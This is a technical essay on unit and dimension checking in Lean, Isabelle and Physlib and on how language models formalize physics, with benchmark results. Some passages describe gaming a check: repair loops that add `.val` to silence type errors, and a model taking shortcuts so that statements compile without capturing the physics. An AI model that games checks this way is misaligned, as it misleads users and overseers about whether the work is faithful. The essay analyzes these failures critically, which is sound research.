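Lean treats two types as interchangeable if it can turn one into the other by unfolding definitions and calculating, which is called *definitional* equality. Proving that two dimensions are equal can also require a law such as commutativity, and Lean doesn't search for such proofs while it checks types. For mass times acceleration, the exponents are specific integers, so Lean adds them. But if `d₁` and `d₂` are variables, there is nothing to calculate, and Lean treats `Scalar (d₁ + d₂)` and `Scalar (d₂ + d₁)` as different types. If *x* has dimension `d₁` and *y* has dimension `d₂`, then *xy* = *yx* doesn't compile as written.

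The remedy is a *cast*, a function that converts a quantity from one type to the other without changing the number. It requires a proof that the dimensions are equal. Tao's cast runs a tactic called `module` to find the proof, so the user normally doesn't have to supply one.

Fractional exponents complicate this. Engineers measure electrical noise in volts per square root of a hertz, and one older unit of charge is cm^(3/2)·g^(1/2)·s⁻¹. Tao had used integer exponents because Lean calculates with them easily. By default, Lean doesn't unfold the addition of fractions, so it wouldn't treat 1/2 + 1/2 as equal to 1 when comparing types. Tao considered making the square root of a second a base unit, which turns √Hz into a whole power. Wieser then pointed out that the line `unseal Rat.add Rat.mul` makes Lean do the calculation, and Tao switched to fractions the same day. The line must be in effect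 wherever someone uses the types, so a generated statement can compile in one file and fail in another.

Bobbin and colleagues need a cast even for *F* = *ma*. Their exponents come from the same field as the values, which can be any field, and this is probably why Lean can't confirm by calculation that the two sides have the same dimension. The cast calls a tactic that tries a series of general simplifiers, and it succeeded in every case they tested. In August 2025, Bobbin had called putting the dimension in the type unusable, because "velocity" and "length/time" counted as different types and each pair needed its own conversion. The automatic cast, for which the paper credits Tao and Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, solved that problem.

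A cast can fail because the dimensions differ or because the tactic is too weak to show that they agree. A repair loop should treat these cases differently, since the first requires a new formula and the second a better proof. Lean can often be used to distinguish them. Moreira-Rosa, who wrote his own units library, showed in the thread that Lean can prove by calculation that energy and mass × speed of light have different dimensions. Such a proof is stronger evidence of a mismatch than a failed cast.

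### Dimensions in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle/HOL has a simpler type system than Lean, and its types can't take numbers as parameters. Foster and Wolff therefore build dimensions out of types. Each base dimension is a type with a single element, two type constructors represent products and inverses, and a function translates the resulting type into a list of exponents. The type `R[L, SI]` contains real-valued lengths in the SI system.

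Isabelle doesn't simplify these types, so it treats length × time⁻¹ × time and length as different types. Foster and Wolff define a relation that compares quantities whose dimensions are written differently, and a cast, `dnorm`, that computes the exponents and rewrites the type in a standard order. Multiplying 5 m/s by 10 s and applying `dnorm` gives a quantity equal to 50 m. If the two dimensions don't match, `dnorm` returns a quantity with numerical value 0. Foster and Wolff accept this because a dimension check guards every use of the cast. Without that check, `dnorm` would turn version A's 2 seconds into a stopping distance of 0 m, which meets any specification.

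The second part of the type separates unit systems. A length in yards from the British imperial system has a different type from a length in metres, so adding the two without converting is a type error. The conversion raises the factor for each base dimension to that dimension's exponent. A yard is 0.9144 m, so a cubic yard is 0.9144³ ≈ 0.765 m³. Within one system, the type records only the dimension, so an hour, defined as 3,600 seconds, has the same type as a second. Isabelle can also prove that 25 m/s equals 90 km/h.

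### Units as part of the type

Moreira-Rosa's library, *lean-units*, can record the unit as well as the dimension, so that a quantity in metres and one in light years have different types. A cast keeps the number and requires the same dimension and scale, as from newtons to kg·m/s². A conversion requires only the same dimension and recalculates the number, as when the library converts an electron mass of 0.511 MeV/*c*² to 9.109 × 10⁻³¹ kg.

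This also separates some quantities that share a dimension. Hertz and becquerel are both "one per second", but the first counts cycles and the second radioactive decays, and users of the library cannot add them without an explicit conversion. Moreira-Rosa (2025) said in *Dimensional analysis*, which announced the library, that the same applied to a value in hertz and one in 1/s. Some users will find this too strict.

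Base dimensions in *lean-units* are names with fractional exponents, so a user can add a currency or a count of shares. A fixed list of base dimensions causes problems, as Dominic Steinitz described in Walck's thread. Laboratories measure the hormone erythropoietin in International Units, which have no conversion to moles, and the Haskell package he used had no easy way to add a base dimension. He had to treat the amounts as moles, so the type checker used the wrong dimension.

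Most of the library's examples use floating-point numbers, which Lean can calculate with but which are awkward for proofs. The library's documentation describes the part for formal proofs as unfinished.

### Quantities that depend on a choice of units

Physlib, the community physics library for Lean, starts from a different definition. Its founder, Joseph Tooby-Smith, proposed in Walck's thread that a quantity is a function that takes a choice of units and returns a value. A choice of units consists of one unit each for length, time, mass, charge and temperature. The quantity has dimension *d* if its value changes by the factor that *d* prescribes whenever the units change. For example, the car's stopping distance is the function that returns 40 for metres and 0.04 for kilometres.

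In Tao's system, the product of two quantities has the sum of their dimensions by definition, whereas in Physlib this is a theorem about scaling. The benefit of proving such rules is clearer for derivatives and integrals. Bobbin and colleagues, like *lean-units*, define the derivative of a quantity by differentiating the bare numbers and declaring that the result has the quotient of the two dimensions. In Physlib, one can prove that the derivative scales like that quotient.

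It can also say that a whole claim is dimensionally correct, meaning that its truth doesn't depend on the choice of units. For the braking car, compare the claims *v*/(2*a*) ≤ *d* and *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d* at 20 m/s, 5 m/s² and 35 m:

| Claim | In metres | In kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| *v*/(2*a*) ≤ *d* | 2 ≤ 35, true | 2 ≤ 0.035, false |
| *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d* | 40 ≤ 35, false | 0.04 ≤ 0.035, false |

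The first claim's truth value changes with the units, which proves that the claim is dimensionally incorrect. The second claim's truth value stays the same for any values, because a change of units scales both sides by the same factor. Physlib calls this property `IsDimensionallyCorrect`. It is useful in proofs because it allows a change to more convenient units. If the unit of time is 4 s and the unit of length is 80 m, the car's speed and deceleration are both 1, so the stopping distance is 1/2 of a length unit, or 40 m.

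The claim *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ 35 is a faithful translation if the reader assumes metres, but it fails the test because 35 is a bare number that stays the same when the units change. It passes only if the author makes the 35 a length.

Refuting a claim requires a change of units that exposes the error, and scaling by primes is convenient. If the numerical values of all lengths double and those of all times triple, a quantity with exponents (*l*, *t*) is multiplied by 2^*l* · 3^*t*, and different exponents always give different factors. By October 2025 Moreira-Rosa had proved this for his library, including for fractional exponents, and he hoped that a single prime-based change could replace the test over all unit systems. It can for checking whether two dimensions are equal, but not for arbitrary claims. For example, doubling a length's numerical value doesn't change whether it is a power of 2,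 but tripling it can.

Physlib's first version of the metre was an `axiom`. Tooby-Smith argued that nature provides no preferred unit of length, so the choice of one has to be introduced somewhere. Wieser preferred Lean's keyword `opaque`, which hides a definition without adding an assumption. Tooby-Smith liked that axioms record which real-world references a theorem uses, but conceded that concerns about soundness outweighed this. If the metre were an axiom, a pipeline that rejects any theorem resting on unfamiliar axioms might reject every result that mentions a metre.

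### Getting the bare number out

All the designs that rely on types let a user extract the stored number. In Tao's library and in *lean-units* one writes `.val`, and this brings version A back:

```lean
example (v : Speed) (a : Acceleration) (d : Length) :
    v.val / (2 * a.val) ≤ d.val := by
  sorry
```

Every expression here is a real number, so Lean compares 2 with 35 as before. Tooby-Smith and Moreira-Rosa debated the same trick using the equation *E* = *mc*, which is missing a square. Moreira-Rosa held that the point of a unit system is to write equations with quantities, and that doing so makes a separate proof of dimensional correctness unnecessary. Tooby-Smith replied that Lean doesn't enforce this rule, so the guarantee depends on a person checking that the user followed it. Physlib's property covers the equation in either form, and one can prove that it is incorrect even when it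 is written with bare numbers.

I think Tooby-Smith's objection is much stronger when a language model is the user. When Lean reports a type mismatch between a time and a length, adding `.val` on both sides is one of the shortest ways to remove the error. A repair loop that stops at the first compiling version would accept that change.

A pipeline could ban `.val` from statements, where legitimate uses are rarer, but proofs need it. Tao's own proof method reduces an equation between quantities to an equation between their numbers. The pipeline would also need to check definitions. Tooby-Smith gave the example of a function that multiplies the bare numbers of a time and a length and declares the result to be a mass. A statement that calls this function contains no `.val`, and Moreira-Rosa agreed that his dimension check can't detect the problem because it relies on the declared type.

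### Temperatures

A temperature of 10 °C is 283.15 K, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K. Both quantities have the same dimension exponents, so a dimension check won't catch the mistake of converting the rise with the formula for a temperature, which gives 283.15 K. Foster and Wolff define a Celsius value *T* as *T* + 273.15 kelvin, which is correct for a temperature but not for a rise.

Tooby-Smith pointed out to Tao that a temperature can't be below absolute zero, while a temperature difference can be negative. Tao made his quantities ordered, so a user can define a type of temperatures that are at least zero. This type enforces the lower limit but doesn't stop anyone from using a difference as a temperature.

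Celsius is a further problem for Physlib, whose units can differ only by a factor, not by an offset. *lean-units* supports the offset in calculations, but when Moreira-Rosa tried to combine it with Physlib, he found no way to extend the dimension test to such conversions. Tooby-Smith doubted that this would make sense even on paper. The ratio *E*/(*k*_B*T*), an energy divided by Boltzmann's constant and the temperature, is a pure number, so it should be the same in all units. It is the same in kelvin and in Fahrenheit-sized degrees counted from absolute zero, but different in ordinary Celsius. Tyler Josephson, one of Bobbin's co-authors, knew of only one equation for which the offset matters, Antoine's formula for vapour pressure, because other formulas use absolute temperatures or differences. A model writing code from a textbook problem in Celsius still has to distinguish between absolute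 temperatures and differences.

### How far dimensions determine a formula

The Buckingham Pi theorem tells us how much freedom is left once a formula has consistent dimensions. Write the exponents of the *n* quantities as the columns of a matrix. The number of independent dimensionless combinations is *n* minus the rank of the matrix, and the matrix's kernel (the vectors that it sends to zero) contains their exponents. For the speed *v*, the deceleration *a* and the stopping distance *d*, the matrix is

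| | *v* | *a* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| time | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Its rank is 2, so there is 3 − 2 = 1 independent dimensionless combination. The vector (2, −1, −1) is in the kernel, which gives *v*²/(*ad*). If the stopping distance depends only on the speed and the deceleration, this combination must be constant, so *d* = *kv*²/*a* for some pure number *k*. Dimensions exclude version A, which doesn't have this form, but they don't determine *k*, so they can't exclude version D, which has 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2.

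Bobbin and colleagues list the Buckingham Pi theorem among their results. Their supplement defines the number of dimensionless combinations and the kernel of the dimensional matrix in Lean, but doesn't prove the theorem's main claim, that every dimensionally consistent law can be rewritten in terms of these combinations.

Their larger example is the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy between two molecules at distance *r*:

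*V* = 4ε((σ/*r*)¹² − (σ/*r*)⁶)

Here ε is an energy and σ a length, so σ/*r* is a pure number. Lean requires one cast to subtract the two powers and another to treat ε times a pure number as an energy. Each cast needs a proof that two dimensions are equal, which the tactic supplies. Bobbin and colleagues then prove that the energy is zero at *r* = σ and derive the formula's slope, which has the dimension of a force. The force is the negative of the slope, but the dimension check would not detect a missing minus sign or a 2 in place of the 4.

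Josephson wanted to take the group's existing Lean function on real numbers, attach dimensions to its inputs and derive the dimension of the output. This proved too hard, so the group rewrote the function using quantities with dimensions. Anyone with a collection of machine-written formulas over ℝ would have to rewrite them in the same way.

### Wrong dimensions in the definitions

A type checker compares a formula with the declared dimensions, so it can't find a mistake that appears in both. Published work on units contains several such mistakes. Boltzmann's constant is an energy per temperature, or kg·m²/(s²·K). In the Lean code that Bobbin and colleagues print, both the value and its declared dimension omit the mass, so the code compiles, although a table in the same paper includes the kilogram. With this constant, *E*/(*k*_B*T*) would have the dimension of a mass, and Lean would reject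 correct formulas that need a pure number there. Another of the printed constants, the luminous efficacy that defines the candela, has time to the power −3 instead of +3.

Moreira-Rosa's list of units, posted in August 2025, defines the katal, a unit of enzyme activity, as a mole times a second instead of a mole per second. Foster and Wolff report that an ounce is about 37.8 g, which is a twelfth of a pound. The everyday ounce is a sixteenth of a pound, or 28.35 g, so their conversion has the right type but the wrong factor.

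Known relationships between units can catch this kind of error, much as auxiliary lemmas test a new mathematical definition. Foster and Wolff check their unit definitions against equations from the SI standard, for example that a joule is a newton times a metre. Requiring that a katal times a second is a mole would have caught the error in the katal. A language model that writes its own unit definitions should have to prove some such equations, preferably ones it didn't choose.

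### Testing versions A, B and D

The designs reject version A as long as it is written with quantities. Its left side is a time and its right side is a length, so the comparison doesn't compile in the type-based systems, and in Physlib the table above refutes it.

Version B is harder to catch because 20 km/h is a valid speed. If the model writes the whole statement, including the line that sets the speed to 20 km/h, every design accepts it, because the dimensions are consistent, the unit is legitimate and the claim doesn't depend on the choice of units. The formal text contains no record that the source sentence meant metres per second.

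The outcome changes if the world model already contains the car's speed as a quantity, 20 m/s, and the specification refers to that quantity. Then nobody types the 20 a second time. The stopping distance comes out at 40 m and the false claim has no proof. If the specification expects a speed in km/h, *lean-units* requires a conversion, which gives 72. But relabelling defeats this:

```lean
noncomputable def relabel (v : Speed) : Speed :=
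  (meter / second).in v • (kilometer / hour)
```

Tao's `in` returns the number of metres per second, here 20, and the rest of the line attaches the wrong unit. The line still compiles because the function takes a speed and returns a speed. The same error can happen when a number is passed through a text file or a prompt, which has no types. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after one program passed values in pound-seconds to another in this way, and no type inside either program would have caught the error.

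Version D passes under every design because of the Pi theorem. In a discussion of a different formula, *defining the force applied to a string* (2024), Josephson had already warned that all the dimensions may match even when the two things shouldn't be equal. Rejecting version D requires some physics, such as an auxiliary lemma about the car's average speed.

### Physlib in late 2026

Physlib has the most maintainers of the Lean projects. Tooby-Smith began it as HepLean, a library for high-energy physics, and later it became PhysLean. By April 2026 it had taken its present name, moved to the community organization that hosts Mathlib, and merged with a library for quantum information. The Lean4PHYS benchmark comes with a separate, similarly named library that language models use when they formalize physics problems.

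The other projects have less support. Tao stopped maintaining his code in August 2025 and invited others to use it. Soon after the paper by Bobbin and colleagues came out, Lean's package index listed their code, ATOMSLab's *LeanDimensionalAnalysis*, as failing to build on several Lean versions. Moreira-Rosa and Tooby-Smith had agreed to combine *lean-units* with Physlib, but in December 2025 Moreira-Rosa had not yet submitted the first changes.

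Physlib now has three parts. The core library accepts only work its maintainers have reviewed closely. PhyslibAlpha takes large contributions, including AI-generated ones, after automated checks and a single quick look. The maintainers don't promise to repair these contributions if they break. The quantum-information part still follows its own conventions.

Reviewers of PhyslibAlpha contributions check that the work is mainstream physics, looks reasonable (for example, is readable and free of axioms) and is in the right place. Authors do not have to use quantities with dimensions to meet these criteria or the ten project-wide requirements. A machine-written formula over plain real numbers can therefore enter the library without a dimension check, unless a reviewer does one by hand.

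## Language models formalizing physics

Language models do two tasks with physics in Lean. In the first, the model tries to prove a given formal statement, and Lean checks the proof. In the second, the model writes the formal statement itself from prose, and a person or an LLM judges whether it is faithful to the prose. The first task is scored on the assumption that the statements are right, but in physics they often aren't, even when experts wrote them and the variables carry units.

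### Two hundred statements written by hand

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) introduces Lean4PHYS, a benchmark for the first task. It contains 200 statements, 104 from college textbooks and 96 from Olympiad material (62 easy and 34 hard). About half concern mechanics. The team turned each question into a claim, so that "find the force" became "prove that the force is ...". A language model wrote a step-by-step solution, and the team took the physical laws and starting conditions from it. One expert then wrote the Lean statement, and at least two experts checked it.

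The Lean4PHYS library has three layers. The bottom layer is Tao's unit system, extended with derivatives and more support for casts. The middle layer adds units and constants for particular topics, such as electromagnetism. The top layer contains theorems about each topic, though so far only mechanics has many.

Eight models tried to prove the statements with and without the library's text in the prompt. The statements always use the library's types, so a model without the text had to reason about types the prompt didn't explain. The table gives the percentage of statements solved, counting a statement as solved if Lean accepted at least one of 16 attempts.

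| Model | Without the library text | With the library text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The average gain was 11.75 points, but Claude and Gemini gained about 32 points each and the three specialized provers gained 3 to 3.5. Those provers had learned from Mathlib-style mathematics and made little use of new definitions in the prompt. None of the three large general models solved any of the 34 hard problems. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

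The first public version of *Lean4Physics* swaps the two figures for Qwen3 8B. Its breakdown by difficulty shows that Qwen solved 13 problems with the library text and 4 without it, which gives the figures in the table. The version submitted to ICLR 2026 has them in the right order, at 7.0% with the text and 2.0% without. Its scores for the other models also differ slightly, with Gemini at 40.5% and 8.5%.

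### One statement, line by line

One of the statements Li and colleagues print, `Ch10_question_4`, is about a gas whose temperature and pressure change. The quantity to find is the cube root of the ratio of the new volume to the old one, which is the factor by which a balloon's radius would grow. The table explains the statement's main lines.

| Line | What Lean checks |
|---|---|
| `(P1 P2 : Pressure) (V1 V2 : Volume)` | These variables now have dimensions. |
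| `(T1 T2 : Temperature) (k : ℝ)` | The temperatures have a dimension too, but `k` is a bare number. |
| `hV1 : V1 = 13 • StandardUnit _` | Lean infers from the type that the unit is the cubic metre. It would accept the same line if the source said 13 litres. |
| `hT1 : T1 = ((1.8*15+273.15):ℝ) • kelvin` | The right side is a temperature. The number in front of `kelvin` is ordinary arithmetic. |
| `hV2 : V2 = V1*T2*P1/(T1*P2)` | The exponents on the right add up to a volume. Leaving out `P2` would cause a type error, but swapping `T1` and `T2` would not. |
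| `hk : k = Real.rpow (V2/V1).val ((1/3):ℝ)` | `.val` extracts a bare number, because the power function accepts only real numbers. |

The `.val` in the last line is harmless because the ratio of two volumes is a pure number. But Lean would also accept `(V2/T1).val` there. Other statements in the benchmark use `.val` more freely. One computes a coefficient of friction by dividing the bare numbers of two forces, so it would still compile if the second force were a mass.

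The mistake is in the temperatures. The inputs, 15 and −44.5, match the standard atmosphere in degrees Celsius at sea level and at 32 km, where the pressure is the 868 Pa given in the problem. In kelvin these temperatures are 288.15 and 228.65, but the statement multiplies the inputs by 1.8, as in a conversion to Fahrenheit, before adding 273.15, which gives 300.15 and 193.05. No common temperature scale converts to kelvin this way. The claimed growth factor is therefore 4.21 instead of 4.52. Gemini and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both proved the statement, and every dimension in it is correct.

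A second printed statement seems to have a larger error. The problem is to find the electric force that two charges of a few billionths of a coulomb exert on a third, a few centimetres away. Coulomb's law gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ N, but the Lean statement, which has a proof, gives 9 × 10⁻²²/32 N, or 2.8 × 10⁻²³ N. The values differ by a factor of exactly 10¹⁸, as they would if the library's Coulomb constant were 9 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 9 × 10⁹. A constant with the right dimension and the wrong value passes every unit check and introduces the error into each theorem that uses it. Comparing the final numbers with the textbook's answers should catch both mistakes.

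### Physics that is already in the assumptions

Another printed problem, `Mechanics_73_University`, concerns the acceleration *a* and the string tension *T* of two connected masses. A student would derive both from Newton's laws. The Lean statement instead assumes that *a* = *m*₂*g*/(*m*₁ + *m*₂), and the goal is to prove that *a* = (*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂))*g*, which is the same formula rearranged. The formula for the tension is both an assumption and a goal, in identical form. Gemini proves that half in a single step, `exact hT`, which cites the assumption.

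Even one of the hard problems has this weakness. It asks how many turns of rope around a post are needed to hold a heavy weight with a light one. The assumptions include both the differential equation for the tension and its solution. The printed proof uses only the solution, so it omits the integration that makes the problem hard.

The way the team wrote the statements probably explains this. If the assumptions come from a worked solution, they can include its intermediate results. The pass rates then partly measure whether a model can rearrange formulas in an unfamiliar notation, rather than whether it can do the physics that the problem names suggest.

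In *AxQM*, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found similar faults in two quantum information benchmarks with 76 published tasks between them. One task is to prove that the quantum phase estimation algorithm gives the right output for a certain input. The formal statement assumes what the algorithm does to simpler inputs instead of constructing the algorithm, so the result follows by adding two terms. In another task, an error *f*(*m*) should shrink at least as fast as *K*/*m* for some constant *K*. The formal statement only requires that for every *m* there is a *K* with *f*(*m*) ≤ *K*/*m*. Since *K* may depend on *m*, choosing *K* = *m* · *f*(*m*) makes the claim true of any function.

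### Training a prover on physics

If provers are weak at physics because they have seen little of it, training them on more physics should help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PhysProver* with lemmas from Physlib. They used 2,933 lemmas for training and 250 for testing, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write ten new conjectures for each training lemma.

Of the 29,330 conjectures, 6,971 (23.8%) compiled. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did substantially worse. The team also tried writing the conjectures in ordinary language and translating them, but the translation models failed to identify the definitions and files each statement depended on. Existing provers then attempted the conjectures that had compiled, and the team added the 2,608 with a verified proof to the training set, bringing it to 5,541 examples.

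The model was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted its proof and 0 otherwise. Proofs containing `sorry` or a similar placeholder always scored 0. Sorting the examples by the length of their known proofs let the model start with the easy ones.

The trained model proved 91 of the 250 test lemmas (36.4%), compared with 85 (34.0%) for the model it started from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 34.4% and GPT-5 proved 26.4%. The six-proof gain over the starting model could easily be due to chance, although the trained model did slightly better in all four areas of physics and also gained 1.3 points on miniF2F, a mathematics benchmark.

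The training data was filtered to conjectures that existing provers could prove, which favors easy ones. The filter doesn't test whether a conjecture is meaningful physics. This matters little for teaching proof techniques, but it makes such a collection an unreliable source of good statements for a model meant to write specifications.

### Letting the model write the statement

Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026), in *FormalScience*, studied the second task. Their system lets one physicist without much experience of Lean produce formal physics with the help of language models. It works in four stages:

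1. The system gives GPT-5.1 five physics derivations that consist only of equations, together with worked examples. The model writes a question and an explained answer for each derivation. The physicist checks that question and answer fit together and asks for changes if they don't.
2. GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 translates the questions and answers into Lean, with complete proofs. Lean's error messages go back to the model until the text compiles.
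3. The physicist asks the model how well the Lean text matches the original and decides whether its reply is acceptable. If not, the model makes the improvements it has suggested and the text goes back to stage 2. The team allowed at most three such rounds.
4. A script splits the batches into single problems and compiles each one again, and any new failures return to stage 3.

FormalPhysics is a set of 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. One expert produced it in about a month for about $50.

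All 200 problems compile because the loop continues until they do. An LLM judge found that 72% of the statements preserved the logic of the source. The expert's review in stage 3 was meant to prevent mismatches with the source, but a reviewer with little Lean experience has to rely on the model's explanation of its code.

Meadows and colleagues then gave the 200 questions to various models, which worked without human help. The table gives the percentage of statements that compiled and the percentage that the judge rated as preserving the logic.

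| System | Compiled | Preserved the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina 7B, one attempt | 51.5 | 10.5 |
| Kimina 7B, with error feedback | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, one attempt | 14.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.1, with error feedback | 17.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, agent | 31.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3 14B variant, agent | 52.0 | 10.5 |
| FormalScience with an expert | 100.0 | 72.0 |

Kimina 7B, a small model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, had the highest compile rate of the models on a single attempt, more than three times that of GPT-5.1, but the judge approved only a tenth of its statements. Meadows and colleagues conclude that it takes shortcuts to produce statements that compile without capturing the physics.

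The compilation and faithfulness percentages come from separate tests, and the faithfulness judge also scored text that didn't compile. At most 14.5% of GPT-5.1's first attempts and 10.5% of Kimina's can have passed both tests, so the two models may have been about equally useful to someone who needs faithful Lean that compiles. Meadows and colleagues describe a trade-off between compiling and being faithful, but their figures show almost no correlation between the two across models, which suggests that the compile rate doesn't predict faithfulness.

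The agents in the table ran on a desktop graphics card and took about half an hour per problem. Before the text reached Lean, a filter rejected anything that contained symbols such as ∂, ∇ or †, which physicists use for derivatives and operators. If Lean reported a missing name or a syntax error, the agent rewrote the whole file. For a type mismatch, it made the smallest edit that might remove the error. In a file with units, that edit could be adding `.val`, and no later step checked the meaning.

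### Four kinds of drift

Meadows and colleagues sorted the differences between the physics and the Lean text into four categories and asked what Lean had verified in each.

In **notational collapse**, a formalization replaces a physical object with a simpler mathematical one. In quantum mechanics, a particle's state |Ψ⟩ is a vector in a space that usually has infinitely many dimensions. Its component at a position *x* is a complex number, Ψ(*x*), whose squared magnitude gives the probability density of finding the particle there. The Lean text for one FormalPhysics problem declares the whole state to be a single complex number. Lean then verified that a complex number times its conjugate equals its squared magnitude, which is true of every complex number and involves no state, position or measurement.

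The change of type can also make false physics provable. In another problem, *q* and *p* are the position and momentum operators of an oscillator, which don't commute and satisfy *qp* − *pq* = i. The source defines the number operator *N* = ½(*q* − i*p*)(*q* + i*p*), which multiplies out to ½(*q*² + *p*² − 1). The Lean text declares *q* and *p* as complex numbers, so *qp* = *pq*. The published statement is still correct because it keeps the terms *pq* and *qp* separate, but with the same declarations one could also prove in Lean that *N* = ½(*q*² + *p*²), which leaves out the ½ that is the oscillator's energy in its lowest state.

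**Abstraction elevation** replaces a calculation with an abstract statement that needs no calculation. One problem derives Gauss's law for gravity, which relates the field through a closed surface to the mass inside, from an equation that holds at each point. The derivation needs two integrals over a volume and a theorem that converts one of them into an integral over the surface. The Lean version replaces the three integrals with arbitrary real numbers, `S`, `V1` and `V2`. Lean verified that `S` = 4π*G* · `V2` follows from the assumptions `S` = `V1` and `V1` = 4π*G* · `V2`, which takes only a substitution.

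**Proof strategy substitution** means proving the same claim by a different method. This is harmless to anyone who only needs the claim to be true.

**Implicit premise selection** makes an unstated assumption explicit, for example that a denominator isn't zero. Meadows and colleagues call it the only clearly beneficial kind. It usually helps, but every added assumption narrows the theorem, and a wrong one can make the theorem vacuous.

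Collapse affected more than 75% of the quantum problems. Of all 200 problems, about a quarter had elevation, a third had substitution, and a quarter had added premises. Only 2% had added premises and no other drift.

Dimension checks catch none of these examples, because collapsed formulas are usually still dimensionally consistent. Ordinary type checking would catch the collapsed state if the library had a type for quantum states and the statement had to use it, since Lean would reject a complex number in its place. A model that has to produce code that compiles will use the types that exist, and Meadows and colleagues blame much of the drift on Mathlib's lack of support for vector calculus and for physicists' notation for states.

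### What the 72% rests on

The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small general model. Meadows and colleagues repeated the test of single attempts and error feedback with a second judge, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. GPT-4.1 mini classified 76.5% of GPT-5.1's single attempts as preserving the logic, while Qwen classified only 28.0% that way. Both judges ranked GPT-5.1 first on every measure, and their verdicts were statistically related, but only weakly (0.28 to 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). For the two strongest models, more than 95% of the disagreements were cases that GPT-4.1 mini accepted and Qwen rejected.

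The finding about which model is best is therefore fairly reliable, but the percentages are not. The team compared the judges with each other, which can't show which judge is more accurate. Some of the conclusions also depend on the judge. Feeding back error messages barely changed the quality of GPT-5.1's statements when GPT-4.1 mini scored them, but improved it by 9 points when Qwen did.

The drift figures suggest that GPT-4.1 mini was too lenient a judge. It rejected 28% of the FormalPhysics statements. If quantum mechanics accounts for at least 40% of the set, collapse alone affects at least 30% of the statements, so the judge must have accepted some statements that had drifted. That 30% does not include the problems in which an abstract assumption replaced the calculation.

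Another approach is to have people grade meaning separately from form. According to Yin and colleagues, QuantumLean-Bench, a benchmark of 931 quantum mechanics problems, does this with a manual rubric that gives credit for a faithful statement even when the Lean text doesn't compile. Manual grading avoids the bias of an LLM judge but takes far more labour.

The compile rates in the table are probably out of date, since the newest models' first attempts at textbook mathematics nearly always compile. Drift may be more persistent in physics, because getting better at Lean doesn't add missing definitions to the library.

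### Deriving the formula instead of assuming it

Yin and colleagues argue that physics is more prone to empty statements than mathematics, because physics texts move freely between a real object and the formula that describes it. Their example is a particle that accelerates steadily from rest. A language model can define the distance travelled as ½*at*² and then prove that it equals ½*at*². Each line looks reasonable, but the result follows from the definition rather than from any physics. A faithful version would start from the motion itself and derive the formula.

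For the braking car, such a version could look like this:

```lean
theorem stops_within_35 (x : ℝ → ℝ) (s : ℝ)
    (hd : Differentiable ℝ x)
    (hx : x 0 = 0) (hv : deriv x 0 = 20)
    (ha : ∀ t, deriv (deriv x) t = -5)
    (hs : deriv x s = 0) :
    x s ≤ 35 := by
  sorry
```

Here `x` is the car's position over time, `deriv x` is its speed, and `s` is the moment when the speed reaches zero. The statement contains no formula for the stopping distance, so a model can't leave out the square as in version A or halve twice as in version D. It also can't declare the speed as a natural number, as in version C, because the derivative of a real function is real. The assumptions imply that `s` is 4 and `x s` is 40, so the claim is false, as it should be. The error in version B is still possible, because someone still has to type the 20.

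The statement is wrong without the line `hd`. Lean's `deriv` returns 0 wherever a function has no derivative, and the car's speed at 4 seconds is also 0. So a function that follows the correct path but jumps to 1,000 m at exactly that moment would satisfy all the other assumptions, and the true claim "the car stops within 45 m" could not be proved.

AxQM applies this approach to nearly all the formal content of a standard textbook on quantum computing. Yin and colleagues used AI to formalize it as 1,019 proof tasks covering 479 theorems and exercises. All the tasks build on one shared library, with separate definitions for states, operators and measurements. The AxQM team changed the types to fit the physics, whereas FormalPhysics adapted the physics to fit the available types. Mathlib's multilinear maps had to be linear in each argument, which ruled out the usual inner product on systems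 with several parts, so the team edited 24 files in its own copy of Mathlib to allow it.

Yin and colleagues rely mainly on reuse as evidence that their definitions are right. For a typical theorem or exercise, 84% of the definitions and lemmas behind it are also used by at least one other item, and more than a hundred items use each of the 2 × 2 Pauli matrices. A wrong entry in one of these matrices would probably have made some proof impossible. Reuse gives much less protection to definitions that only one exercise needs, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the library has the intended meaning. Most of them work for a company that builds such systems, and they have invited outside physicists to review the statements.

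### Formalizing whole results

Some AI-assisted projects aim at a single large result. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used coding assistants to construct the simplest quantum field theory, in which particles don't interact, in Lean and prove that it satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. These axioms are properties that a theory must have to count as a quantum field theory, so the project had to prove them rather than assume them. The first release relied on some unproved assumptions. The group and other Lean users later proved or avoided these, and the result now depends only on Lean and Mathlib.

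Formalization has also exposed a false theorem in a physics paper. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) describes an effort to add a published result to Physlib. The result gives conditions under which the energy has a lower limit in a theory with two Higgs fields instead of one. Its main theorem is false for some cases on the boundary between stable and unstable, a problem not previously suggested in the literature. According to the formalization paper, the error should have little effect on later work, but it is believed to be the first non-trivial error that formal verification has found in a research-level physics paper. The attempt to prove the theorem revealed the error, which a type check on the statement would not have found.

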